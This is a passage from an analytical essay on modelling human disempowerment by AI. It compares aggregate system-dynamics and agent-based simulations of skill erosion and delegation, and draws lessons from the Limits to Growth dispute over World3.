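A limit that works in a one-country model can fail when there are several countries. Suppose the model also includes a rival country that starts at 30 percent too but has no limits, and that every 10 points by which the rival is ahead adds 1 point a year to the pressure on the first country. Delegation in the first country falls to about 21 percent after five years and then starts to rise again, even though its regulators are as strict as ever.

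The figure of 1 point is invented, and the effect would disappear if delegating more gave the rival no advantage. Having several countries could also help keep people in charge, because if one country does so and prospers, others have an example to copy. A one-country model can't include this.

### Five years or fifty?

The example based on Caosun and Aral's model ends in a small long-run loss, but after five years output is still 1.2 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Someone who ran the model for just five years would see only the gain and recommend using the AI.

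Catrinescu's model adds junior and senior workers. Firms need fewer juniors at first, and in every version where junior employment reaches a low point, it does so in 2027. AI then takes over more of the work that once required experience, so juniors with AI can do it more cheaply, and their share of staff rises from 58 percent to 66 percent by 2035. But juniors become senior only by practising tasks that AI can't do, and fewer of these remain. The firm runs short of seniors in 2032, and the resulting loss reaches 1.5 percent of its tasks by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050.

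These dates deserve little weight because Catrinescu sets the path of AI adoption in advance and describes the rate at which AI absorbs unwritten expertise as the model's least identified parameter. The order of events is more useful because it shows why there could be good results for junior workers in 2035 even as the supply of experts is failing.

Keating reports that some control theorists recommend running a model for five times its longest delay, which would be fifty years if training an expert takes ten. But Keating also advises against using a model beyond the period in which its structure makes sense, and few assumptions about AI will hold for fifty years. For example, if AI learns to do all the missing experts' work, output could recover while humans kept losing leverage. A modeller could still run the model for fifty years to explore what might happen, but should not present the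 result as a forecast.

### Who decides what counts?

Whoever sets a model's boundary decides whose losses count and which remedies the model can test. A model without a government can't include a tax on AI, however well the tax might work. Caosun and Aral's model includes managers' incentives, so bonuses tied to future skill appear as a remedy, but a union contract does not.

The Swiss philosopher Werner Ulrich developed boundary critique to make such choices explicit. He asks who benefits from a plan, who controls the resources, whose expertise counts, and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. He asks each question both about how things are and about how they ought to be.

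In *When stakeholders cannot be involved in a modelling process*, Meinherz, Espín and Salazar apply Ulrich's approach to their own work on Dutch housing. A government agency wanted to know how reforms would affect mid-priced homes. It had chosen three groups whose decisions mattered (commercial investors, housing associations and municipalities) and interviewed their representatives. Three agency staff then drew the diagrams with the modellers. The participants found the process useful and reached a consensus, but their agreement was poor evidence that the model's boundary was right. The reforms were supposed to keep homes affordable, yet the three groups did not include tenants or buyers. Meinherz and colleagues judge the agency's selection unsatisfactory, citing Ulrich's point that choosing the stakeholders also defines the area of policy under discussion.

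*System dynamics modelling and the use of evidence to inform policymaking* (2022) raises the concern that the model officials use to analyse a problem also influences which data they consider relevant. A ministry that adopted the AccComp diagram might start collecting test scores and training records, but it would have no reason to ask who gained from the time the software saved. Someone who cared about that question would have to object before the data collection started.

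### Can anyone test a wide model?

One objection to including everyone's concerns in a model is that the model becomes impossible to test. The table of society-level links has 13 rows. If each link's sign had a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 13 were right would be about one in four. A simulation would also need a strength and a delay for every link, and with so many adjustable numbers it could fit almost any history. Huang and Vishnoi's model has only three main settings, which researchers could estimate by watching people do repeated tasks.

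This is a good reason to keep a model small, but testing a small model doesn't justify its boundary. A model that perfectly fit one worker's skill would not show whether governments still need taxpayers. A wider model doesn't necessarily include the right things either, as critics of World3 pointed out.

A reasonable compromise is to start with a small model that researchers can test, add one disputed loop at a time, and report which loops reverse the conclusion, since those are the ones worth measuring. For instance, if the conclusion depends on whether AI needs fresh human knowledge, researchers could check whether AI has improved more slowly in fields where people have stopped publishing what they know.

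## Aggregate models and agent-based simulation compared

A modeller can enlarge a model by adding loops or by replacing its single average person with many separate people. Modellers with limited time often have to choose between the two.

Suppose 100 people each give 10 percent of their tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. If everyone starts with a skill of 0.6, they all reach full skill under Huang and Vishnoi's equations with the default settings. If half start with a skill of 0.2 and half with a skill of 1, the average is still 0.6, but the weaker half end up with no skill. An aggregate model that tracks only the average gives the same result for both populations.

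An agent-based model simulates each person or firm separately, with its own rules for deciding what to do and often its own contacts.

| | Aggregate model | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | Stocks, such as average skill, and the flows that change them | Separate people or firms |
| Data it needs | Totals and averages over time | Also how individuals differ and who influences whom |
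| Cost of running it | Usually seconds | Many runs per setting, because chance makes each one different |
| Explaining a result | Trace a few loops | Harder, since the result may depend on who met whom |
| What it can show | Overall growth, decline and tipping points | Also inequality, local clusters and unlikely outcomes |

Models can also fall between the two. For example, a modeller can split one stock of workers into trainees and experts, and then split those groups again.

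### A disease simulated both ways

*Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2008) tests how much averaging matters by simulating the same disease with both methods. The aggregate model divides 200 people into four stocks: those who can catch the disease, those infected but without symptoms, those who are ill, and those who have recovered or died. It treats everyone within a stock as alike and able to meet anyone else. The agent-based model uses the same average contact rates, infectiousness and durations, but follows each person.

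Rahmandad and Sterman tried five networks of contacts. In the first, everyone could meet everyone. In the random network, each person had about ten contacts chosen by chance. The small-world network had mostly local contacts and a few distant ones, and in the scale-free network a few people had a great many contacts. In the ring, people met only the five neighbours on either side. The researchers ran each network 1,000 times with people who had equal contact rates and 1,000 times with people whose rates differed.

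They then checked whether the equations' predictions fell within the range that covered 95 percent of the simulated epidemics. The predicted date of the peak was within that range in all ten combinations. The predicted number of people ill at the peak was within it for every network except the small world and the ring, but the predicted total number infected was within it in only three combinations.

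This test is lenient because the simulated epidemics varied so much. In the scale-free network with unequal contact rates, the epidemic peaked on day 44 on average, compared with day 48 in the equations, but the 95 percent range ran from day 4 to day 75. Rahmandad and Sterman reply that health officials have to prepare for that whole range anyway, so a four-day error hardly matters to them.

Differences between people made the epidemic start faster but infect fewer people in total, because the most sociable people tended to catch the disease first. They spread it quickly and then recovered or died, and those who remained had fewer contacts. Clustering slowed the disease, since infected neighbours kept meeting the same people. In 1.8 to 6.8 percent of runs, depending on the combination, the disease died out before it had infected a tenth of the population, an outcome the equations can't show.

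When Rahmandad and Sterman adjusted the equations' parameters to match individual simulated epidemics, the median R² exceeded 0.985 in every combination, even for the ring. But in the clustered networks, the equations matched the curve only with wrong parameter estimates. An average-person model fitted to figures on AI adoption could also have wrong parameters, and the good fit would not reveal the error.

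The choice of model could also change a policy decision. In the scale-free network, reducing contacts as cases rose cut the share of people infected by 75 percentage points when everyone had the same contact rate, and by 59 points when contact rates varied. A quarantine that did as much harm as infecting 65% of the population would be worthwhile only in the first case.

Yet this one policy changed the results more than most of the added detail did, reducing the total infected in the equations from 98 to 19 percent. People who reduced their own contacts out of fear would have a similar effect, so Rahmandad and Sterman warn against leaving out such feedback to make room for detail. By the same reasoning, a model with thousands of separate workers but no response from regulators could be less useful than a simple one that includes that response.

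### Park and colleagues' two thresholds

Park and colleagues also used both methods. In their equations, the state with full skill and no delegation remains stable until the AI's capability, K, reaches 1. Their agent-based version is the 100-person simulation that they also used to study AI failures. In this simulation, the AI can do 70 percent of tasks and fails on 5 percent of steps, and a little random noise affects each person's skill. They tried 50 values of K, with 50 runs of 200 steps for each value.

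| AI capability, K | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The fall is steepest near K = 0.85. Park and colleagues explain that chance pushes some people across the boundary between the two basins of attraction before K reaches 1.

Chance may contribute to the gap between the thresholds of 0.85 and 1, but the two thresholds apply to different starting points. K = 1 is the point at which even people with nearly full skill, who delegate almost nothing, are no longer safe. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10 percent of their tasks. From there, the printed equations lead to collapse even at K = 0.80 without randomness, because delegation soon outpaces learning. The paper's supplement reports a threshold near 0.85 for the equations. The starting point therefore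 seems to explain much of the gap. The printed equations also omit the 70 percent limit on what the AI can do, which may be why they lead to collapse sooner than the simulation does.

The threshold moved between about 0.82 and 0.92 when Park and colleagues varied the rates of learning and forgetting, peer pressure, and the range of tasks AI could do. This is only a rough guide because, according to the supplement, the ranges came from earlier runs with different baseline values.

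Required practice lessens the collapse in the simulation but doesn't prevent it. At K = 0.9, one AI-free day in five leaves capability at 0.305 instead of 0.159. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but people still lose more than 60 percent of what they started with.

The published averages also omit how skill varies between people, which an agent-based model can show. An average of 0.594 could mean that everyone has lost some skill, or that some people have lost nearly all of it and others very little. The paper's error bands show variation between runs, not between people.

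### Can test scores measure K?

Park and colleagues estimated K for real AI models by dividing their test scores by those of human experts. They capped each ratio at 1 and averaged the results across general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025. By this measure, AI reached the threshold in March 2023.

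That conclusion depends heavily on one exam. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its average to 0.83, just below the threshold. Exam results are also a poor guide to how much work people will hand over to AI. Matching the human score on the medical exam didn't mean GPT-4 could run a clinic.

These models are now several generations old, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably reach the cap on all four tests. The measure could then no longer distinguish a better AI from a worse one, and at K = 1 the equations would imply that no population can keep its skills for long. This is hard to check against events since 2023, because the simulation's steps don't correspond to a fixed length of time.

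### Why it matters who has the skill

The model by Frigerio and colleagues, in which people copy others who do better, gives a clearer comparison. They wrote equations for average skill and AI use, and also simulated 4,000 individuals. On a scale where fully skilled work without AI is worth 1, the equations for averages predict that a population can end up with either high or low AI use if AI-assisted work is worth between 0.33 and 0.92 before crowding lowers its value. When the model tracks individual skill, this range shrinks to about 0.79 to 0.96, so a population that relies on AI can return to unaided work more easily.

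The averages-only equations go wrong because they compare AI with a person of average skill. Suppose half the population uses AI and the average skill is 0.5. If people's skills adapt about as fast as they switch between working with and without AI, unaided workers have an average skill of 0.75 and AI users have 0.25. People deciding whether to copy an unaided worker therefore see the results of someone with a skill of 0.75, not the 0.5 used in the equations.

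Frigerio and colleagues fixed the equations by adding one variable, the covariance between skill and AI use, which measures how strongly the two go together. The new equations matched the simulation well, but averages can still hide a polarised population. In three simulations, about 40 percent of people used AI and average skill was about 0.6. Most people had near-average skill when they switched often between using AI and not using it, but were either highly skilled or had almost no skill when they rarely switched.

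Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, found that populations with the same averages can end in opposite states. For example, 70 percent of people might use AI, with an average skill of 0.6 and each person either an expert or without any skill. By the boundary between the two outcomes that Lambiotte fitted to the simulations, everyone eventually gives up AI if all the non-users and 43 percent of the users are experts. If only 13 percent of the non-users but 80 percent of the users are experts, everyone ends up using AI. Experts who work unaided give others a reason to copy them, while an AI user's skill fades until they stop using AI.

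These outcomes can be predicted without a full simulation. Lambiotte used equations that track the share of people who use AI and the average and spread of skill among users and among non-users. Predictions from these five variables were correct for 93 to 98 percent of individual runs, about as accurate as predictions based on repeated simulations. Predictions from average skill alone were correct for 81 to 97 percent.

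Lambiotte simulated 10,000 people who all relied on AI and had lost their skill, then had 20 of them stop using it. The 20 could start a general return to working without AI only if AI-assisted work was worth less than about a third of an expert's work. Otherwise, they went back to AI before they had relearned enough for others to copy them. That threshold depended on how fast people relearned, but not on how fast they had forgotten. If this also holds in reality, retraining would do more to make a return possible than slowing the original loss would. But Lambiotte did not fit the model to data. Anyone in the model can also copy anyone else, so it can't show whether people who quit AI do better when they stick together.

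### Simulated job markets and language-model agents

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI costs 70 percent of a human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. When AI costs the same as people and firms dismiss nobody, it rises by 9.2 points, entirely because firms hire fewer people. Cheaper AI raises unemployment less in the model because it leads firms to expand. The 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller rise is 3.5 to 4.6 points, but this reflects only random variation across 30 runs, not uncertainty about the model's rules.

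In Fofanah's model, how firms screen applicants affects who gets hired but not how many people AI displaces. A study of which workers lose out would therefore have to include screening, though a forecast of total unemployment could omit it.

Some newer simulations use language models to make the agents' decisions. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), a language model chooses what each worker does next based on the worker's job, wage and exposure to AI, and fixed rules then update jobs and wages. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms that learn about AI partly from other firms in their network, to test whether insurance would speed up adoption. Modellers who use language models don't have to write a rule for every choice, but language models may not choose as people do.

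There is some evidence that language-model agents don't adopt new things the way people do. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) reports that artificial agents supported a new policy or adopted a new technology after fewer others had done so than human subjects needed. Simulations that use language models to represent workers could therefore exaggerate how far AI spreads. In one run described in *Bias Cascade* (2026), two agents adopted first, and four of the other 14 followed in a clustered network, compared with seven in a random one. The designers had expected more adoption in the clustered network, where people hear from several adopters at once. This is only one run, but it is a reason to check such agents against human behaviour before using them to study clustering.

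### Which disempowerment questions need agents?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which labour's share of the economy falls towards zero while the economy grows and people live on investments or government payments. An aggregate model is enough to study labour's share, or the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, because each is one total divided by another.

Inequality of skill is harder to study with averages. Surgeons' average skill is the same whether a tenth of them keep their full skill and the rest lose theirs, or all of them keep a tenth, but only in the first case can anyone still teach. A model of the average firm similarly leaves out firms that refuse to delegate to AI, though a few successful ones might persuade others to follow. Modeling clustering also requires separate agents, or at least separate groups. Ten schools that limit AI might support one another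 if they are in the same city, but drop their limits one by one if they are far apart.

A hybrid model can use agents only where they are needed. *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) uses agents for the individuals and teams in a research project and system dynamics for the project's overall progress. A hybrid model of disempowerment could represent firms as agents that each decide how much to delegate to AI, and use stocks and flows for tax revenue and regulators' expertise. The wages firms pay would contribute to tax revenue, and regulators would set limits on the firms. The models by Park, Frigerio and their colleagues and by Lambiotte contain no government, so they can show people losing skills but not losing political influence.

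Such a hybrid would need data on which firms copy one another, and those data are hard to get. A modeller could start by splitting the firms into two stocks, those that delegate heavily and those that hold out, and model firms individually only if that split changed the answer.

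## What the dispute over The Limits to Growth shows

The world models of the early 1970s, Forrester's World2 and its successor World3, also averaged over everyone on Earth and projected more than a century beyond any data. Both models drew fierce criticism immediately, and people still argue about them, especially World3, which was the basis for *The Limits to Growth*. Several of the criticisms apply equally to models of human disempowerment by AI, though some of the best known do not.

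### Relations that nobody had measured

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in a paper subtitled *Measurements without Data*. His main charge was that the model had 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships, by his count, and that none came from actual data or empirical studies. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends Forrester, quotes this charge in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018). Nordhaus told Oltmans in an interview in *On Growth* (1974) that until someone checked the model, it could just as well refer to an ant colony.

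Population was his main example. In World2, he said, population grows faster as people get richer, so everyone eventually ends up on the edge of starvation. But almost every study had found that growth slows as people get richer.

Forrester and his colleagues Low and Mass replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken one equation out of the model and compared it with data in which other variables had also changed. Suppose an extra $1,000 of income per person raises population growth by 0.1 percentage points if nothing else changes, but the crowding and pollution that come with it lower growth by 0.3 points. A graph of income against population growth will slope downwards, even though the link between them has a plus sign. When Forrester and his colleagues ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose. Bardi notes that Myrtveit re-examined the question in *The World Model Controversy* (2005)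 and agreed with them.

The reply is right about the graph, but it doesn't show that the equation is correct. Births could fall because of crowding, as in World2, or because richer people choose smaller families. If a country gets rich without getting crowded, births should fall only under the second explanation. Canada is such a country and has a low birth rate, which favours Nordhaus, although one country is only a rough test of a model of the world.

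Bardi also argues that Forrester and the *Limits* team set their constants from historical data, which is a partial defence at best. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a critique from 2026, summarises the work of a group at the University of Sussex, whose 1973 book appeared in America as *Models of Doom*. Sam Cole, one of the group, could find only two real figures in World2, the world's population in 1900 and in 1970. World3 had three times as many equations, but Cole thought the data behind them were no better.

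### Technology and prices

Nordhaus also complained to Oltmans that nobody in World2 invents anything or reacts to scarcity. Prices don't rise as resources run out, firms don't recycle, and governments don't step in.

In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) examined the version of World3 used in *Beyond the Limits*, the sequel to *The Limits to Growth*. He counted about 150 variables and only seven changes since 1972, including lower birth rates and an option for industry to invest in reducing pollution. The model still had no continuing technological progress.

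He used a much simpler growth model to show how much this omission matters. In that model, output per person rises only if

h > (1 − ω − δ)n + λμ

where h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth, and μ is the fraction of the remaining natural resources that people use each year. The other symbols are the shares of output due to labour (ω), capital (δ) and natural resources (λ). Nordhaus set ω = 0.6, δ = 0.2, λ = 0.1, n = 0.01 and μ = 0.005, which gives a threshold of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percent a year.

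| Technological progress per year | Growth of output per person per year | Output per person after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.31% | 73% of the starting level |
| 0.25% | 0% | Unchanged |
| 1% | 0.94% | 2.6 times the starting level |
| 2% | 2.19% | 8.9 times the starting level |

Nordhaus estimated the historical rate in developed countries at 1 to 2 percent. A modeller who sets this rate to zero assumes the decline in advance.

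Nordhaus's own result also depends on a favourable assumption, because the equation lets people replace scarce land and minerals with labour and machines without limit. If each unit of output instead needs some minimum amount of a scarce resource, growth has to stop unless someone finds a way to use less. Nordhaus accepted this, adding that prices can signal such a scarcity but can't prevent it. He concluded that only evidence about technology and substitution could settle the dispute.

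World3's baseline run of 1992 has done badly. In that run, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 percent over the next three decades, while industrial output per person peaks around 2010. Both have instead risen since those dates. Anyone who had relied on the dates would have made serious mistakes, though this doesn't refute the idea that growth has limits. Defenders can point out that World3 has improved. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) note in *Recalibration of limits to growth* that the thirty-year update added a technology sector that adapts to conditions.

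### How small changes alter the outcome

The *Limits* team wrote in 1992 that overshoot and collapse had been by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. Supporters still make this argument, according to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026). Nordhaus answered that the runs had varied the wrong assumptions. Doubling the model's resources or harvests only delays the end of growth, because the model still lacks technological progress. Sahoo's simulation of institutional capacity has the same weakness, because its equation never lets capacity recover.

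Modellers who start from other structures get very different results. *Understanding World Models* describes results ranging from mass starvation in this century to prosperity for two or three times the present population.

Cole and his Sussex colleague Robert Curnow found that the outcome also depended heavily on the parameters. If the simulation started in 1850 instead of 1900, the modelled world collapsed in 1970. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 study by Vermeulen and de Jongh, which showed that the model was so sensitive to some parameters that the modellers had to tune them to get the published results.

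If the relations in World3 describe the twentieth century but should not be expected to hold in 1850, as a defender could reply, then they changed a great deal in one century, and there is little reason to trust them for the whole of the next. Donella Meadows herself acknowledged that the model could not take the world from the Industrial Revolution to whatever follows.

Nordhaus also worried that even simple models can be unpredictable. He showed this with a toy model in which income depends on the number of workers and higher income leads to more births. Depending on the values of two constants, output per person grows steadily, settles into a regular cycle or fluctuates chaotically. In the chaotic case, a tiny difference in the starting point eventually leads to a completely different path. Nordhaus did not show that World3 behaves this way.

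### A study tool or a forecast?

In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND Corporation paper, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model as a policy tool. Allen thought such models needed much more scientific work before policymakers could rely on them.

The usual reply is that World3's builders never meant it as a detailed forecast, and Turner (2008) repeats this when comparing the model with later data. In *Groping in the dark*, Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann (1982) report that modellers at a conference on seven global models agreed that computer models of social systems could give inexact understanding but not precise predictions.

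The modellers weakened this defence by not always keeping to it. Hayes points out that *The Limits to Growth* makes blunt statements about the next hundred years despite its disclaimers. He also reports that Forrester told a congressional committee that governments should curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Such a policy could leave many people hungry, so it needs far better evidence than an exploratory model can provide.

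Hayes contrasts World3 with climate models. Hundreds of climate scientists have spent decades collecting measurements and estimating their uncertainty, and they can rely on well-understood physics. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two, without a statistical analysis of its errors.

### Comparisons with later data

Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run best, and reached the same conclusion with forty years of data. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a newer version of World3 and found a closer match with two other scenarios. In one, the world has twice the resources and pollution causes the collapse. In the other, widespread use of technology postpones the decline until near 2100. Nebel and colleagues suggest that Turner and Herrington may disagree because they used different versions of the model and slightly different measures.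 Even so, almost fifty years of data were not enough to distinguish clearly between a scenario of collapse within decades and one of growth for most of the century.

Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3 itself, using a computer to search for the values of 35 parameters that best matched the data. This reduced the total error by 18 percent compared with the standard run. The simulated world still overshot and collapsed, but most peaks were higher and came a few years later.

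| Quantity | Error in the standard run | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Services per person | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Each error is a fraction of the average real value. For food, the researchers compared yearly growth rates, so an error of 1.11 means the simulated growth rate typically missed the real one by more than the average real growth rate. The match also got worse for resources and welfare. Several comparisons rely on loose proxies, such as carbon dioxide for all pollution, fossil fuel use for all non-renewable resources, and an education index for all services.

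The model still produced a collapse after Nebel and colleagues changed its numbers, but this is only modest evidence that a collapse will happen. They kept the model's structure, so Nordhaus's objection to the earlier runs still applies.

The predicted peaks are now close enough to check. Resilience puts the start of the decline at the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population. Bardi (2025), in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, argues that such models can start to be used for prediction as the date approaches. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post from January 2026, compares the adjusted curve with motor vehicle production and finds that production has not followed the simulated slump. One industry is weak evidence about industrial output as a whole, but unlike the earlier comparisons, this one can test the turning point.

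A model of delegation to AI could fit today's data and mislead people in the same way. In the earlier example of logistic adoption, the delegated share D grows as dD/dt = 0.4D(1 − D) until AI does every task. Suppose that in a second model, resistance stops delegation at half of all tasks, so dD/dt = 0.446D(1 − D/0.5).

| Year | Delegation without a limit | Delegation with a limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|
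| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 74% | 45% |

No survey is likely to be accurate enough to tell these models apart in the first three years. Early data can rule out a model that gets the growth phase wrong and can help estimate how fast growth is, but they contain very little information about a balancing force that has hardly begun to act.

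Modellers can also make a model impossible to refute by repeatedly adjusting it. If they move the peak back a few years each time it doesn't arrive, no observation will count against the model. They should state in advance which result, by which date, would make them give it up.

### The general charges against system dynamics

Other critics object to the method as a whole. Featherston and Doolan (2012) assessed the main criticisms in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*. They hoped to strengthen the field, so their agreement with a criticism is stronger evidence than their rejection of one.

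| Charge | Conclusion of Featherston and Doolan |
|---|---|
| Models fit history poorly | Mostly rejected, because an exact fit is not the aim, but they accept that modellers disagree about how to use historical data |
| Models claim to foretell the future | Rejected, because the results hold only if the assumptions do |
| Models deny free will | Rejected, because circumstances influence people's decisions and people can change those circumstances |
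| Society is too open to outside events | Partly accepted, because the method mainly explains behaviour that arises inside the system |
| Models reduce society to its parts | Partly accepted, with a call for more theoretical work |
| Models ignore differing views | Partly accepted, because group mapping helps but more needs doing |
| Models neglect hierarchy | Largely accepted, because equations can include rules but the field has little theory of hierarchy |
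| Large models are nearly impossible to test | Accepted as a fault of many applications |

The disagreement about historical data arises because system dynamics modellers try to explain a system's behaviour from within the system, but wars, oil embargoes and other outside shocks also shape the historical record. A model without those shocks can't match the record, and adding them improves the match without testing the feedback loops. Featherston and Doolan do not resolve this problem.

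They attribute many of the other criticisms to a poor understanding of the method. That explanation is fair to Forrester in the argument over the population equation, but people don't need special training to see that leaving out technological progress makes decline more likely in the model.

Some of the disagreement is also about values. Myrtveit describes the dispute over the world models as one about facts, theories, principles and values, so better data alone would not end it. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that choosing the scenarios in World3 involved value judgements. Similarly, two people could accept the same simulation of AI but disagree about whether a comfortable life without political influence counts as a collapse.

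### Criticisms that apply to models of AI

The criticism that a model's relations are assumed applies to nearly all the AI models. Huang and Vishnoi chose their settings to illustrate a pattern, and Park and colleagues fitted only one of their two equations to data. Several arrows in the society-level map are reconstructions that are not based on measurements.

Critics of these models could also repeat Nordhaus's mistake with the population graph. If radiologists were more skilled at hospitals that use more AI, this would not refute the minus sign between AI use and skill, because rich hospitals may both buy more AI and attract better doctors. A fair test would compare similar doctors with different amounts of AI, which is why the randomised experiments matter more than adoption figures.

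The turning points in the AI models are mostly untested, but modellers could test them by using the Sussex group's idea of starting a simulation at an earlier date. Suppose the tool in Huang and Vishnoi's basic equations is a pocket calculator. It makes practically no mistakes, so under the equations anyone who uses it at all moves towards having no skill in arithmetic. Calculators have been cheap since the 1970s, yet American adults in Liu and colleagues' control groups solved about three-quarters of their fraction problems unaided.

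The loss may take longer than fifty years. Schools may also keep restoring the skill, an effect the equations leave out. Someone who applies the same equations to AI should therefore explain why schools or everyday practice would not protect skills this time. A good reason may be that students can use AI for far more of their schoolwork than they could a calculator.

Leaving out adaptation is just as serious. Suppose automation removes 3 percent of people's tasks each year and new tasks add m percent. After 50 years, people have 22 percent as many tasks as they started with if m is 0, 61 percent if m is 2, and 165 percent if m is 4. A model that leaves out new tasks therefore produces decline by assumption, much as World3 did by leaving out new technology. Kulveit and colleagues address this by arguing that AI may take the new tasks too, but this is a claim about m, which someone has to measure.

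Nordhaus was hopeful because people can often replace scarce resources with something else. In the disempowerment thesis, substitution is the worry, since firms and governments may replace people. By Nordhaus's reasoning, if every unit of output needs some minimum of human work, that work becomes the scarce input as AI becomes abundant, and its share of income rises towards 100 percent. This need for human work would protect people's leverage, although an essential input is a danger in a model of natural resources.

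Adding prices to the AI models would not necessarily make their projections more optimistic. A rising oil price encourages people to use less oil, whereas a falling AI price encourages them to delegate more to AI.

Featherston and Doolan also point out that system dynamics can simulate a shift in dominance between loops that the modeller has already drawn, but handles the formation of new loops less well. This could matter a great deal for AI. For instance, AI agents might begin to negotiate rules with one another in a way that no current diagram includes. Featherston and Doolan suggest that modellers compare scenarios with entirely different structures, instead of only changing the numbers in a single structure.

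Neglecting hierarchy is also a problem in the society-level map. A legislature can raise or lower delegation by a few points a year, but it can also forbid a use of AI outright or change who is allowed to make the rules. A single variable for limits on delegation can't distinguish a weak rule that covers everything from an absolute ban on AI judges.

The modellers in *Groping in the dark* agreed that social and political forces would shape the future most, and that their models represented these forces least well. World3 could still track population and food without them, but a model of disempowerment has to include them because they are what it is supposed to explain.

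### Criticisms that matter less

The charge of determinism is weak here, because Kulveit and colleagues describe what could happen, and the equations produce different outcomes when people make different choices. Modellers who publish a date for the point of no return invite the charge, but they can avoid it by stating their assumptions.

The smaller models of AI disempowerment, such as Huang and Vishnoi's, are also not open to the complaint that nobody can understand or test them, though a simulation of the whole society-level map would be. Huang and Vishnoi's model can't behave chaotically either, because the paths of two smooth equations of this kind can never cross.

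Failure to match exact historical dates is a good reason to reject a system dynamics model of disempowerment by AI if someone uses it to schedule a policy, but not if its purpose is to compare possible futures.

Forecasts can also change the behaviour they describe. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* gives the example of Covid-19, when early models assumed that nobody would act to slow the spread. If warnings about lost skills lead schools to restrict chatbots and skills then hold up, the warnings were not necessarily wrong. But a modeller could give this excuse for any failed forecast. Comparing schools that restricted chatbots with similar schools that did not would show whether the excuse was true in this case.

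### Physical quantities and human leverage

People who argued about World3 sometimes disagreed about what its quantities meant. *Beyond the Limits* proposed that the world aim for industrial output of $350 per person a year, and said this could provide the material comforts of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus pointed out that average income in rich countries was about 58 times as high. Dennis Meadows replied that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that, even on this reading, the figure was too low by a factor of 11.

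But both sides could at least count people, barrels of oil and tonnes of grain, which is how we know that food per person did not peak in 1994.

Human leverage has no agreed unit, so a similar forecast about it would be much harder to check. Suppose a model predicts that leverage will halve by 2040. By then, labour's share of income might have fallen by a tenth, a day's strike might cost firms twice as much because they keep smaller stocks, and the share of tax from wages might not have changed. The modeller and the critics could each choose the figure that suited them. A forecast about one named indicator, such as the share of tax from wages, would be far easier to prove wrong, but it would cover only part of what people fear losing.
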